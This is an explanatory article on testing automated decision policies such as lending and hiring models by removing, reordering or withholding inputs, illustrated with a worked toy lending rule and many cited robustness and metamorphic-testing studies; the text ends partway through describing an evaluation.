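# Testing an automated decision policy by removing, rotating and withholding its inputs, and what such tests can certify

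## What it means to test a decision by changing its inputs

An automated decision policy is a rule or system that turns inputs about a case into a decision. Examples include a bank's scoring formula, a trained model that ranks job applicants, a language model that reads claim files, or a chain of several of these. Such a policy can be tested by changing its inputs and checking whether the decision changes. A lender's staff might take an approved application, blank out the credit report and run the file again. If the policy now refuses the application, the approval depended on that report. Most of these tests require only permission to submit cases and read the decisions, not access to the policy's code.

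A deliberate change to an input is a perturbation, and a change of decision that follows it is a flip. The flip rate is the share of tests that produce a flip. Whether a flip indicates a problem depends on what someone claimed about the policy before the test. An invariance claim is a claim that the decision should stay the same under a specified change, such as a different first name on a CV. A sensitivity claim is a claim that the decision should change, or that the policy should withhold it, under a specified change. For example, a lender that loses every proof of an applicant's income should not go on approving the loan. Testers need both kinds of claim because a policy that approves everybody satisfies every invariance claim, even though no lender would want it.

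"Policy" here means the whole path from inputs to decision. If a bank tests only its model, and a later rule overrides the model for small loans, the results describe the model and not the bank's decisions. Testing the whole path matters even more in the cases described in *Data Patching* (Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026), which draws on interviews with 41 people in Bangladesh whose valid records lost their standing on the way from one institution to another. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, so auditing each separately would have found nothing wrong. The paper also notes that audit findings may lapse once someone updates the system, so a test result applies only to the version of the policy that was tested.

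### Removing, rotating and withholding

Ablation means removing an input, a group of inputs or a component of the process, as with the blanked credit report. Capital One, the American bank, uses the term for both features and model components in its account of explainable AI. An input group is a set of inputs that come from one source and would fail together, such as all the fields of a credit report. It usually makes sense to remove the whole group, because a lender whose link to the credit bureau goes down loses every field at once.

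Most models cannot run with an input missing, so the tester has to replace a removed input with a substitute, called the baseline value. The choice of baseline can determine the outcome. For example, a credit history of zero years describes someone new to credit, rather than someone whose report is missing. Machine-learning researchers have worked on this problem for years, mostly to explain models rather than to pass or fail them. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods all simulate the removal of features and measure the effect. Some insert a neutral value, some average over a range of plausible values, and others train a separate model without the feature. The paper traces this reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two situations alike in every circumstance but one.

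Rotation means reordering inputs, or swapping them for others that should count the same. In hiring, a tester might give a screening model the same ten applications in a different order, or change only the name on a CV.

Opinion pollsters have long used reordering. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* reports an October 2003 poll in which 45% of respondents favoured legal agreements for same-sex couples when the question followed one about marriage, and 37% when it did not. Pollsters rotate or randomise the order between respondents, which spreads the bias evenly but does not remove it. A tester wants to see the effect, so the tester compares the orders instead of averaging over them. Pew generally does not shuffle a scale that runs from "excellent" to "poor", because its order carries meaning, though it may reverse the whole scale for part of the sample.

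The method of exchanging one input for another comes from studies of discrimination. For *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026) sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 job advertisements in the United States in 2016 and 2017, assigning names and qualifications at random. For management jobs, Black men, Black women, White women and Hispanic men received 18 to 28 percent fewer callbacks than otherwise identical White men. The same design can be used to test software. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) apply it to a ranking model and include the flip rate among their nine measures. Most of these researchers work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, which has a commercial interest in such audits being cheap.

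An embargo withholds information, either until a date or from a particular part of the process. A lender that wants to know how its model would have decided last March has to withhold from it everything learned after March, above all whether the borrower repaid. An embargo by access doesn't depend on a date. For example, a firm may withhold an applicant's photograph from the model that scores the written test.

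The word is common in financial backtesting, the practice of replaying a trading strategy on past prices, where it has a narrower sense. Analysts leave a gap between the period they test on and any later data they train on, because neighbouring days resemble each other and training on them would reveal the test outcomes. *Hopfield Networks for Asset Allocation* (2024), for instance, sets the gap at 21 days, about one business month. A related difficulty is that outcomes arrive late. According to Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, if an outcome takes $H$ periods to become known, a case from time $s$ may help to train a model that decides at time $t$ only when $s + H \leq t$. If loans take twelve months to count as good or bad, a loan made in March 2025 cannot help to train a model that decides in September 2025.

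Keeping the dates in order does not guarantee that this condition holds. In *When Alpha Disappears*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the split between training years and test years, but ran one backtest that traded at the opening price on signals built from the same day's high, low, close and volume, which no trader could have known at the opening. For a simple linear model on large American stocks, the Sharpe ratio (a measure of return relative to risk) rose from 0.68 to about 22. The researchers then used an embargo as a test by masking the later figures. The gain collapsed, while the results of the backtest that had used only information available at the opening hardly changed.

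Ablation, rotation and embargo come from practices that developed largely separately, so they do not form a standard suite. Even within automated hiring, Yashwant and colleagues describe their work as joining four largely separate literatures. Anyone who combines the three methods has to write down what each one involves in a test protocol, the list of cases, changes, baseline values, tolerances and repetitions that defines a test.

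### One flip against many passes

To claim that a policy $f$ is invariant is to claim that $f(t(x)) = f(x)$ for every case $x$ and every change $t$ within the claim's scope. A single pair of $x$ and $t$ for which the two sides differ disproves the claim, but a passing test confirms the equality only for the pair tested.

Tests that change a decision's inputs usually leave very many variations untested. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) describes a decision model that scores a list of options in rotated orders, shifting the list by one place each time. One of its tasks has 18 options and therefore 18 rotations. But 18 options can be arranged in about 6.4 quadrillion orders, so a policy that passed in all 18 rotations would still have been tested in almost none of them. It might be safe in the rest, but the passes alone do not establish that.

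A flip refutes the invariance claim only if the intended change to the input caused it, and two other causes are common. Many language models choose their words partly at random and may answer the same question differently on a second run, so a protocol has to fix the number of repetitions. The perturbation may also have changed more than intended. Yashwant and colleagues warn that this can happen when a language model writes both the original CV and the variant with a different demographic signal. If the variant also reads as slightly less qualified, a lower ranking does not refute the invariance claim.

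A passed test is evidence in the same way that any sample is. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) tested whether personal narratives shifted the decisions of language models that had been told to ignore them. With random sampling switched off, the average shift was −0.1%, with a confidence interval from −2.3% to +2.1%. This estimate applies to the kinds of narrative tested, and the average could be near zero even if individual decisions flipped in opposite directions.

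A run of passes is evidence only if the test could have failed. The tester can check this by planting a known fault and seeing whether the test detects it. The strength of the evidence also depends on who picked the cases. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, observes that due diligence questions usually examine the configuration a fund manager chose and seldom the ones the manager did not choose, where fragility is most likely to be.

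A sensitivity claim is false if the decision stays the same in even one case where the claim says it should change. If a lender states that its policy will always withhold approval when all proof of income is missing, one approval without such proof refutes the statement.

### Three things called certification

People use "certified" for at least three different results, and a policy can have any one of them without the other two.

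A protocol certificate is a record that a policy behaved as stated under one test protocol, and others can recompute it. It does not cover changes outside that protocol. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) use "certificate" in this sense in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* and say that theirs is "not a formal robustness certificate". Their procedure removes input groups one after another, up to a fixed number $K$, and records which removal flips the decision. If none does, they record $K + 1$, which means only that the decision survived that sequence of removals. Removing a different set of $K$ groups might still have flipped it.

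A formal guarantee is a proof, possibly with a stated error probability, that covers every change in a defined set, including changes nobody tried. This is much stronger than a test result, but it applies only to that set. For example, a proof that no reordering of the options can change the decision does not cover cases where an option is missing.

It matters which system a guarantee covers, because it is sometimes easier to prove something about a modified policy than about the original. The main example is a voted policy, which runs the original on many perturbed copies of a case and returns the majority decision. Even if the voted policy is proven stable, the original may be as unstable as before, so a firm that deploys the original gets no benefit from the proof. The two policies can also differ in accuracy. The model in the *AnyJev Technical Report* offers a related comparison, although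 it averages its scores over all rotations instead of counting votes. On four combinations of model and task, averaging protected the user from an unlucky order, scoring 3.5 to 9.3 points above the worst single rotation, but it only matched the best rotation or fell up to 2.3 points below it.

An official approval is a statement, made under a law or a standard, that something meets set requirements. The international standard ISO/IEC 17000 uses the general term attestation for such statements. The *Certification* entry in the glossary of Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure association, defines certification as attestation by a third party. The glossary's *Attestation* entry notes that the resulting assurance is not by itself a legal guarantee. For most categories on the European Union's list of high-risk AI uses, the provider assesses its own system through internal control, without an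 outside assessor, according to the European Commission's *Article 43* page. An approval can rest on perturbation tests, which change a system's inputs to see what happens, or on paperwork about how a company manages risk, so a borrower cannot tell from the word "approval" alone whether anyone ran such tests.

### A toy lending policy

The worked example for each kind of test is a small invented policy. A lender decides on a loan from five inputs: income records, bank-account flow, a credit report, a confirmation from the employer, and the text of the application. Each input is either favourable or not, and the favourable ones earn points.

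| Input | Points if favourable |
|---|---|
| Income records or bank-account flow (either one suffices) | 30 |
| Credit report | 15 |
| Employer confirmation | 10 |
| Application text | 10 |

The lender approves the loan at 40 points or more. Income records and bank-account flow share a single award, so an applicant with both gets 30 points and not 60. Written as a formula, with each letter equal to 1 when its input is favourable and 0 otherwise, the score is

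$$30 \cdot \max(I, B) + 15C + 10E + 10T$$

where $I$ stands for income records, $B$ for bank-account flow, $C$ for the credit report, $E$ for the employer's confirmation and $T$ for the text.

The applicant in the example has all five inputs in her favour. Her score is 30 + 15 + 10 + 10 = 65, which is 25 points above the threshold, and the lender approves the loan. Because the whole rule is known, anyone can compare a test's result with what the policy does, which is rarely possible with a trained model.

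## Stating what the decision should and should not depend on

Testers should write down what a policy's decision should and should not depend on before they run any test. Otherwise, anyone who dislikes a result can decide afterwards whether the change to the input should have mattered, and the test can no longer count against the policy.

A written claim specifies the cases it covers, the change made to them, the expected result and a tolerance. An invariance claim requires that $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ for every case $x$ in scope, where $f$ is the policy and $T$ the change. A sensitivity claim specifies a different result. If the possible decisions are ordered from least to most favourable (refuse, refer to a person, approve), the claim can specify a direction, such as $f(T(x)) < f(x)$, which means the decision must become less favourable. It can also specify the outcome, such as $f(T(x)) = \text{refer}$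 when a document is missing.

If the answer is supposed to stay the same, the change must not alter the question. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026), a study of models that choose from a list of options, points out that shuffling the options preserves the question, whereas adding an option or revealing new evidence can change it. A lender that ranks ten applicants for a limited fund can claim that the order in which they are listed makes no difference, but it can't claim the same about adding an eleventh applicant.

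Some policies produce a score, and the tolerance limits how far the score may move. *Metamorphic Testing for Clinical ML Models* (Wu, E and Chen, 2026) makes claims of this type for models that predict a patient's risk. When a change makes the patient sicker, it requires $f(T(x)) \geq f(x) - \epsilon$ with $\epsilon = 0.01$, so the predicted risk may not fall by more than 0.01. When a change should not matter, it requires $|f(T(x)) - f(x)| < 0.05$. The decision can still change when the score stays within its tolerance. In the toy lending policy, a 10-point drop makes no difference to an applicant who has 65, but an applicant who has 40 loses the loan.

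For a policy that sometimes answers the same case differently on a second run, the tolerance has to apply to a rate. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, studied language models that read a written set of safety rules and judge whether another AI system complied. They subtract the flip rate on identical reruns from the flip rate under the change:

$$\Delta_{\text{flip}}(T) = P_{\text{flip}}(T) - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

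If 8% of verdicts flip when someone rewords the rules, and 3% flip when nobody changes anything, the rewording accounts for 5 percentage points. Weng and colleagues decided in advance to treat an effect above 5 points as practically important.

### Metamorphic testing

None of these claims requires anyone to know the right decision on a particular case. That is useful in lending, where nobody can say for certain whether an applicant ought to get a loan. Software engineers call this difficulty the oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of determining which output is correct. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 as a way around the problem, and Meta, NASA and Google have since used the method.

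Take a program that computes sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 does know that $\sin(\pi - x) = \sin(x)$. The tester runs the program on 1.2, the source input, and on $\pi - 1.2$, the follow-up input, and reports a fault if the outputs differ by more than rounding error. The rule that connects the two runs is a metamorphic relation. *Gimitest* (2026), which describes a tool for testing policies trained by trial and error, writes the general form as

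$$r_i(x, y) \implies r_o(P(x), P(y))$$

where $P$ is the program. If the inputs $x$ and $y$ stand in the relation $r_i$, the outputs must stand in the relation $r_o$. For an invariance claim, $r_o$ is equality.

The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a metamorphic relation is a necessary condition for correctness. A violation therefore reveals a fault even if nobody knows the right output. The condition is not sufficient, because a program that returns zero for every input also passes the sine test.

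*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) adapted the idea to language software in a tool called CheckList. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing the city named in a tweet to an airline. Its directional expectation tests make a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make the predicted sentiment more positive. CheckList also has minimum functionality tests, which are simple examples with known answers.

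The researchers ran these tests on commercial sentiment-analysis services in late 2019. Swapping place names changed the prediction of Google's service in 20.8% of cases. Adding a negative phrase made its output more positive by over 0.1 in 34.6% of cases. The services have changed since then, but the division into invariance and directional tests is still used.

### The policy that approves everyone

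Invariance claims alone cannot rule out a policy that approves everybody. Such a policy ignores its inputs, so a lender could truthfully report a flip rate of zero for it.

The usual reply is to pair each invariance claim with a sensitivity claim. Besides rewording their safety rules, Weng and colleagues replaced a strict version with a lenient one. A model that ignored the rules would pass the rewording test but fail this second test. The rules did affect the four models in their main experiment, where replacing strict rules with lenient ones flipped between 32% and 71% of verdicts, nearly all from "unsafe" to "safe". But rewordings that three annotators had certified as equivalent also flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the rerun rate. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) applies the same pairing to a language model that decides on mortgages, comparing decisions for Black and White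 names and checking that approvals rise with the credit score.

This reply works only if the sensitivity claim requires the output to change, and many published directional tests don't require this. A model that assigns everyone the same risk satisfies the formula $f(T(x)) \geq f(x) - \epsilon$ from Wu and colleagues, because its output never falls. Similarly, a model that rates every tweet as neutral passes CheckList's test with negative phrases.

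To exclude constant policies, a claim has to fix the decision both before and after the change:

$$f(x) = \text{approve} \quad \text{and} \quad f(T(x)) \neq \text{approve}$$

A policy that approves everyone violates the second part, and a policy that refuses everyone violates the first. *TrustJev* (2026), on language models that must follow rules while reading untrusted evidence, recommends scoring test pairs this way, requiring both answers to be correct. An unchanged answer could mean that the model followed its rules or that it neglected the evidence.

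One such pair doesn't establish much. A policy that uses only income would pass a test that removes the proof of income, so each input that should matter needs its own sensitivity claim.

### Excessive invariance

Making a policy more stable can also make it ignore changes that matter. Researchers in image recognition call this excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, constructed images with visibly different content to which a network assigned identical probabilities across all 1,000 of its categories.

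Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explained why reducing one of the two failures can increase the other. Developers often assume that any alteration of the pixels smaller than some limit $\epsilon$ should leave the label as it is, but the size of an alteration is a poor guide to whether it changes what the image means. Suppose the smallest alteration that turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 has size $\epsilon^*$, while some larger alterations, such as shifting the digit sideways, leave it a 3. A model that is stable only up to $\epsilon^*$ may still change its answer on the larger, harmless alterations, while one that is stable beyond $\epsilon^*$ will still answer "3" when people see a 5.

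We could solve this with a distance measure under which every 3 is closer to a given 3 than any other digit is, but not by adjusting $\epsilon$. The paper proves that constructing such a measure is as hard as the recognition task, because anyone who had one could classify an image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

The researchers then examined a model that was proven, for 87% of the test images, to give the correct original label under any alteration within a stated limit. They altered images within that limit, trying to change which digit people saw. The model agreed with human labellers on 63% of 100 images altered by an algorithm and 12% of 50 images altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it covered some changes that should have altered the model's answer. A lender whose affordability rule has a fixed cut-off would make the same error if it claimed that a 2% change in income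 never matters.

Language models show a similar conflict. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained a model to withstand the replacement of words by synonyms. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but the success rate of attacks that inserted an antonym, which usually changed the right answer without changing the model's, rose from 56% to 63%. Training on both kinds of replacement lowered both rates compared with ordinary training, to about 26% and 35%, though it protected less against synonym attacks than training on synonyms alone.

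Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, found the same insensitivity in six commercial models that nobody had trained for this purpose. They took 50 published programming problems and reversed each task by changing one word, such as "max" to "min". Only 54% of the resulting programs departed from the original solution. The share that adapted correctly may be lower, because the researchers counted any program that failed the original tests as adapted, including broken ones.

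These results are a reason to report both rates for every version of a policy. Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *MAWILE*, did so for three language models that grade other models' answers. On a set of conversations, the small model Gemma 3 4B was the most stable of the three, changing its grade after fewer than 3% of harmless edits. It also had the lowest detection rate, lowering its grade for only about half of the answers that the testers had deliberately made worse. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its grade after about 12% of harmless edits but lowered it for about two thirds of the worsened answers. A buyer who compared only the responses to harmless edits would have chosen Gemma. On mathematics problems Gemma came last on both measures, so a low detection rate doesn't always come with greater stability.

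### Choices that settle the verdict in advance

How the tester groups the inputs determines what a flip means. *Beyond Outcome Gaps* (2026) simulates a credit audit that holds financial fields fixed, such as income and the amount requested, while varying identity cues and possible proxies for social background, such as city, university and employer. The toy lending policy awards points for an employer's confirmation, so a flip after a change of employer could be a fault under one protocol and the expected result under another. Settling who may decide that a difference is irrelevant is part of the audit. Grouping also matters when inputs can substitute for each other. If a tester removes income records and bank-account flow one at a time, the toy applicant keeps all her points both times, so proof of income appears to have no influence.

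The reported flip rate depends on which cases are tested. To compare clear and ambiguous cases, Weng and colleagues drew 150 of each from a collection in which only about 10% are ambiguous. The overall flip rate in such a sample differs from the rate in ordinary use. If 2% of clear cases and 12% of ambiguous ones flipped, the rate would be 7% in the balanced sample but 3% in the natural mixture. Sensitivity tests also need cases in which the decision can still get worse. Hassell and colleagues skip answers that already have the lowest grade, and a lender should likewise test the removal of documents on applications that the policy approved.

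The changed case must still be coherent. If a tester deletes the payslips but leaves a reference in the application to "the attached payslips", the policy may react to the contradiction rather than the missing proof. Wu and colleagues discard any record in which the changed value is physically impossible, such as a blood pressure outside 80 to 220. That is a sensible minimum, but checking one field at a time will miss contradictions between fields.

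Discarding cases can also hide a fault. When Wu and colleagues planted a fault that made all blood pressures negative, their filter discarded all 61 test records and the violation rate was 0%. They note that this was not a pass, since no test had taken place. A protocol should therefore record how many cases remain after filtering.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) distinguish such outcomes in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates*. Besides "pass" and "fail", their verdicts include "skip" for a missing precondition, "out of domain" for a changed case that the claim doesn't cover, and "inconclusive". One claim they tested was that mirroring the input to a model of fluid flowing past a cylinder should mirror its output. In the standard test set the cylinder sat 7.2 millimetres off-centre, so the exact claim did not apply. The model failed the test on a symmetric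 grid, where the claim did apply.

Changes that should alter the decision are harder to produce than harmless ones. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) described general procedures for producing them as difficult to specify. In experiments by Hassell and colleagues, using a different language model to write the changes shifted the flip rate on harmless edits by an average of 0.5 percentage points and the detection rate for worsened answers by 7.5. A detection rate therefore means little unless the protocol specifies who or what wrote the changes.

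Finally, the claim itself may be wrong. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) observes that exceptionally high incomes may go with volatile self-employment, which can legitimately lower the chance of repayment, so the claim "more income never hurts an applicant" may not always hold. Wu and colleagues plan to have doctors review their claims and to check each one against real patient data, but they had done neither for their pilot. In that pilot, three models violated a claim about one heart measurement in 77% to 87% of cases. Without the review, it is hard to tell how many of these violations are due to errors in the models and how many to an error in the claim.

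### A protocol for the toy lending policy

The table sets out a protocol for the toy policy. Applicant A, from the worked example, has all five inputs in her favour and scores 65 points. Applicant B has only favourable income records and a favourable credit report, and scores 45 points. The policy must approve both before any change, or the sensitivity claims have no baseline.

| Claim | Case | Change | Expected decision | Validity check |
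|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: the order of the inputs is irrelevant | A | Present the five inputs in all 120 orders | Approve | Each input appears exactly once |
| Invariance: the applicant's name is irrelevant | A | Replace the name with others from an agreed list | Approve | All documents carry the new name |
| Invariance: she does not need the employer's confirmation | A | Remove the confirmation | Approve | The application text does not mention it |
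| Invariance: later information is irrelevant | A | Delete every entry dated after the decision | Approve | Every remaining entry has a date |
| Sensitivity: approval requires proof of income | A | Remove income records and bank-account flow together | Do not approve | The application text gives no income figure |
| Sensitivity: the credit report matters in a marginal case | B | Make the credit report unfavourable | Do not approve | The fields of the report agree with each other |

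The remaining settings apply to every row. A removed input earns 0 points, which is the chosen baseline. Because the policy is a fixed formula, the tolerance is zero flips from the expected decision, and a second run of each test only checks that the software is consistent. The tester counts cases that fail the validity check as untested and reports their number separately.

The last row shows why the protocol has to name the case. An unfavourable credit report lowers applicant B's score from 45 points to 30, and he loses the loan. The same change lowers applicant A's score from 65 to 50, and the lender still approves her. If the tester had written that row for applicant A, the policy would have failed the test while doing what the lender designed it to do.

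## Ablation: removing inputs and components

The removals in the toy lending protocol were easy to choose because anyone can read the formula. A tester of a trained model has no such formula and has to find the important removals by trying them.

### The procedure

An ablation test of a single case runs as follows.

1. Sort the inputs into groups that would fail together. If the developers turned one raw field, such as type of employment, into six yes-or-no columns, all six belong in one group.
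2. Choose a baseline value for each group and write it into the protocol before the first run.
3. Run the unchanged case. Record the decision and the margin, which is the distance to the point where the decision would change.
4. Remove one group, run the case again, and record the new decision and margin. Put the group back before removing the next one.
5. Remove pairs of groups, then larger sets, up to a maximum size that the protocol specifies.
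6. Report the smallest set that flipped the decision, along with how many sets of each size the test covered.

The loss of margin from removing group $g$ is

$$\delta_g(x) = m(x) - m(x_{-g})$$

where $m$ is the margin and $x_{-g}$ is the case with group $g$ at its baseline value. In the toy policy the margin is the number of points above the threshold, which is 25 for the example applicant. Recording it is worthwhile because a removal can leave the decision standing and still use up most of the distance to a refusal.

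If a model returns probabilities, the loss of support from removing an input is easier to see in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audits typed decision models, which are language models that return a probability for each option on a declared list instead of writing text. In one example, an emergency patient has two warning signs, either of which would justify immediate care. Removing one sign might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8, a large loss of support, while the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Someone looking only at the probabilities would conclude that the sign hardly mattered.

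### What to put in the place of a missing input

There are several ways to represent an absent input, and each answers a different question.

| Method | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Leaves the input out, if the policy accepts an incomplete case | What does the policy decide when this input fails to arrive? |
| Neutral value | Inserts a mean, a median or a code for "missing" | What would the policy decide if this input were unremarkable? |
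| Shuffling | Inserts the value from another case, picked at random | How much does the decision depend on this input belonging to this case? |
| Conditional draw | Inserts a value from cases that resemble this one in their other inputs | What does this input add to the information in the others? |
| Retraining | Trains a new policy without the input | Could some policy manage without this input? |

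These methods can give very different results for the same policy. Suppose a lender approves applicants exactly when their income records are favourable and ignores everything else. Half of all applicants have favourable income records, half have favourable bank-account flow, and the two match for 95% of applicants. The tester removes the approved applicants' income records.

If the tester marks the records as unfavourable, which is the baseline in the toy protocol, all of the approvals flip. Shuffling flips about 50% of them, because half of the borrowed records are unfavourable. Drawing from applicants with the same bank-account flow flips only 9.5%, since the draw usually returns the value that was there before:

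$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

A new policy trained to make the same decisions from bank-account flow alone would refuse 5% of the approved applicants.

All of these figures are correct. A lender worried about an outage in its income data should look at the 100%, because its current policy will fail completely. The 5% is the relevant figure for a lender deciding whether it can stop collecting income records, but it describes a policy the lender doesn't yet have, and the existing one depends on those records as much as before.

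The main objection to ablation is that it creates cases the model never saw. A trained model gives sensible answers for cases similar to its training data, but nobody knows much about its behaviour elsewhere. Shuffling might give a 22-year-old applicant a credit history of 30 years. If the decision then changes, credit history may matter, or the model may be responding erratically to an impossible applicant. The statisticians Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch have argued against shuffling for this reason.

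A benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs. As Cenacchi and colleagues describe it, ROAR takes a method that ranks features by importance, removes the top-ranked features from the whole dataset, and retrains the model. Because the new model has learned from incomplete cases, a loss of accuracy reflects the missing information. Each removal requires a full training run, and the result no longer describes the deployed model.

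Delaunay's audit gives some idea of how much the choice of replacement matters. Its smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, judged whether one sentence follows from another. Delaunay either deleted words or replaced them with a placeholder, and measured the average fall in the probability of the model's original answer. Removing the words that an explanation method had ranked as most important lowered the probability by 0.66 with deletion and 0.60 with the placeholder. Removing random words lowered it by 0.20 and 0.30 respectively. The placeholder itself therefore caused some of the fall measured with it, and the gap between important and random words shrank from 0.47 with deletion to 0.30 with the placeholder. A tester can check any baseline value in the same way, by removing inputs at random and measuring the effect.

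The objection has less force when the test imitates a failure that will happen in practice. If the link to the credit bureau breaks and the lender's software fills in zeros, the model will decide the application using those zeros. The right baseline is then the value that the production software inserts, however unnatural. The objection matters much more when someone uses the flip to explain why the policy approved an ordinary, complete application.

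### Redundant inputs in the toy policy

For the applicant with all five inputs in her favour, removing one input at a time gives these results:

| Removed input | Score | Margin lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income records | 65 | 0 | Approve |
| Bank-account flow | 65 | 0 | Approve |
| Credit report | 50 | 15 | Approve |
| Employer confirmation | 55 | 10 | Approve |
| Application text | 55 | 10 | Approve |

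Removing any single input doesn't change the approval, and neither does removing nine of the ten possible pairs. Removing the credit report with either the employer's confirmation or the text lowers the applicant's score to exactly 40, which is still enough. Removing the income records and bank-account flow together is the only pair removal that reverses the decision, because it leaves her with 35 points.

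A tester can try all 31 possible sets when there are five inputs, but 20 groups give 616,665 sets of up to ten groups for each case, so testers use shortcuts. A common one is greedy search, which ranks the groups by how much the margin falls when each is removed alone, then removes them in that order. In the toy policy it removes the credit report (50 points), then the employer's confirmation (40) and then the text (30), and reports that the decision flips after three removals. The true minimum is two, so the search makes the policy look more robust than it is.

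Ranking the remaining inputs again after every removal doesn't help, because removing either proof of income causes no loss while the other is present. Beam search, which keeps several promising sets at each step instead of one, finds the pair only if it keeps at least four single inputs after the first step. If it keeps only three, it keeps the credit report, the confirmation and the text, and discards both proofs of income.

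The lender approves exactly when the applicant has at least one proof of income and at least one of the other three inputs. Approval takes 40 points. Any proof of income earns 30 and any one of the other inputs supplies the remaining 10, but those three inputs together earn only 35. Only two minimal sets of inputs reverse the approval when removed, the two proofs of income and the three other inputs. Greedy search finds the second, larger set.

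Leave-one-out, the method in the table above, measures each input only while all the others are present. Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this limitation by measuring an input in every possible company. Imagine adding the inputs one at a time, in a random order, to an empty application. An input's Shapley value is the average change that occurs when it arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

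Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the result when the policy has only the inputs in $S$, which is 1 if the lender approves and 0 if it doesn't. Income records turn a refusal into an approval when they are added before bank-account flow but after at least one of the other three inputs. That happens in 30% of orders, so their value is 0.30, and bank-account flow has the same value by symmetry. The other three inputs get about 0.13 each. Removing inputs in order of value, highest first, takes out both proofs of income first, and the decision flips after two removals.

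If $v$ is the score instead of the decision, the credit report and the two proofs of income each have a value of 15 points. They tie in the ranking, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule determines whether the search finds the pair at once.

Shapley values also leave something out. If the lender demanded both proofs of income instead of either one, the two would again get equal values. To tell these situations apart, the tester can compare four scores: with both inputs, without the first, without the second, and without either. For the two proofs of income this gives

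$$65 - 65 - 65 + 35 = -30$$

A negative result means that the inputs can stand in for each other, and a positive one means that they work only together.

### Leave-one-out and Shapley methods on planted rules

Delaunay tested these methods on typed decision models with rules whose answers were known. The instruction was to classify a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained certain code words, such as "velvet" or "cobalt". These words have no medical meaning, so a model that followed the instruction could only have been responding to the rule. The analysis used only the cases in which the model followed the rule. These were common for the larger models but made up only about a third of cases for the smallest.

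When one code word was enough and the note contained two of them, deleting either one left the probability of "immediate" at 0.97 or higher. Leave-one-out, which deletes one word at a time, placed 71% of the true code words at the top of its ranking, and 64% when there were three interchangeable words. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from up to 512 combinations of present and absent words, found all of them in both tests. When the rule used a single word, or required two words together, both methods found every code word.

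These tests are small, with 28 evaluations for each of the two rules with interchangeable words, but they show the same failure as in the toy policy, this time in models whose internal workings nobody had written down. Delaunay also tried to recover each rule's logic with a pairwise comparison like the one above. For three interchangeable words, the comparison gave the right logic in 57% of evaluations with probabilities and 89% with log-odds. For rules that required two words together, probabilities did slightly better, at 100% against 92% for log-odds.

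Leave-one-out did better than KernelSHAP, a Shapley method, on a set of artificial triage notes, most of which contained only one or two warning signs. About 55% of the words that leave-one-out ranked highest came from the sentences describing those signs, compared with about 48% for KernelSHAP and about 33% for a random ranking. Leave-one-out also needs only 51 runs for a 50-word note, instead of several hundred. It makes sense to start with single removals and then use the remaining runs to test combinations, especially of inputs that carry the same information.

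### Counterfactual Fragility Certificates

Cenacchi and colleagues use greedy removal to produce a standard record, or certificate, for models that decide from tabular data, such as credit files. For each case, the software follows the greedy path described above, up to a depth $K$ (10 by default). It also weakens the inputs gradually, for instance by moving them part of the way towards the baseline, and records the smallest weakening that flips the decision.

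The certificate stores the order of removal, the number of removals at the first flip (written $k^*$), and a measure of how fast the margin disappears. This measure averages the share of the original margin lost at each step:

$$\text{RCMA}(x) = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \max\left\{0,\ \frac{m(x) - m(x^{(k)})}{|m(x)|}\right\}$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the case after $k$ removals. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If we use points as the margin and a depth of three, the toy applicant loses 0, 15, 25 and 35 of her 25 points along the greedy path. The shares are 0, 0.6, 1 and 1.4, so the average is 0.75.

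A final score ranks cases for human review. It gives equal weight to the loss of margin, $1/k^*$, and a term that is larger when a milder weakening flips the decision. Producing the removal path takes one run for the original case, one for each group and one for each further step. With 20 groups and the default depth, that is 31 runs, and the graded weakening adds more.

The researchers tested whether this score could identify brittle decisions, using nine types of model on seven public datasets, three of them about credit. They called a decision brittle if the model was at least 90% confident in it and a separate set of disturbances either flipped it or cut its margin by at least half. The disturbances masked groups at random, dropped values within groups, and added limited noise.

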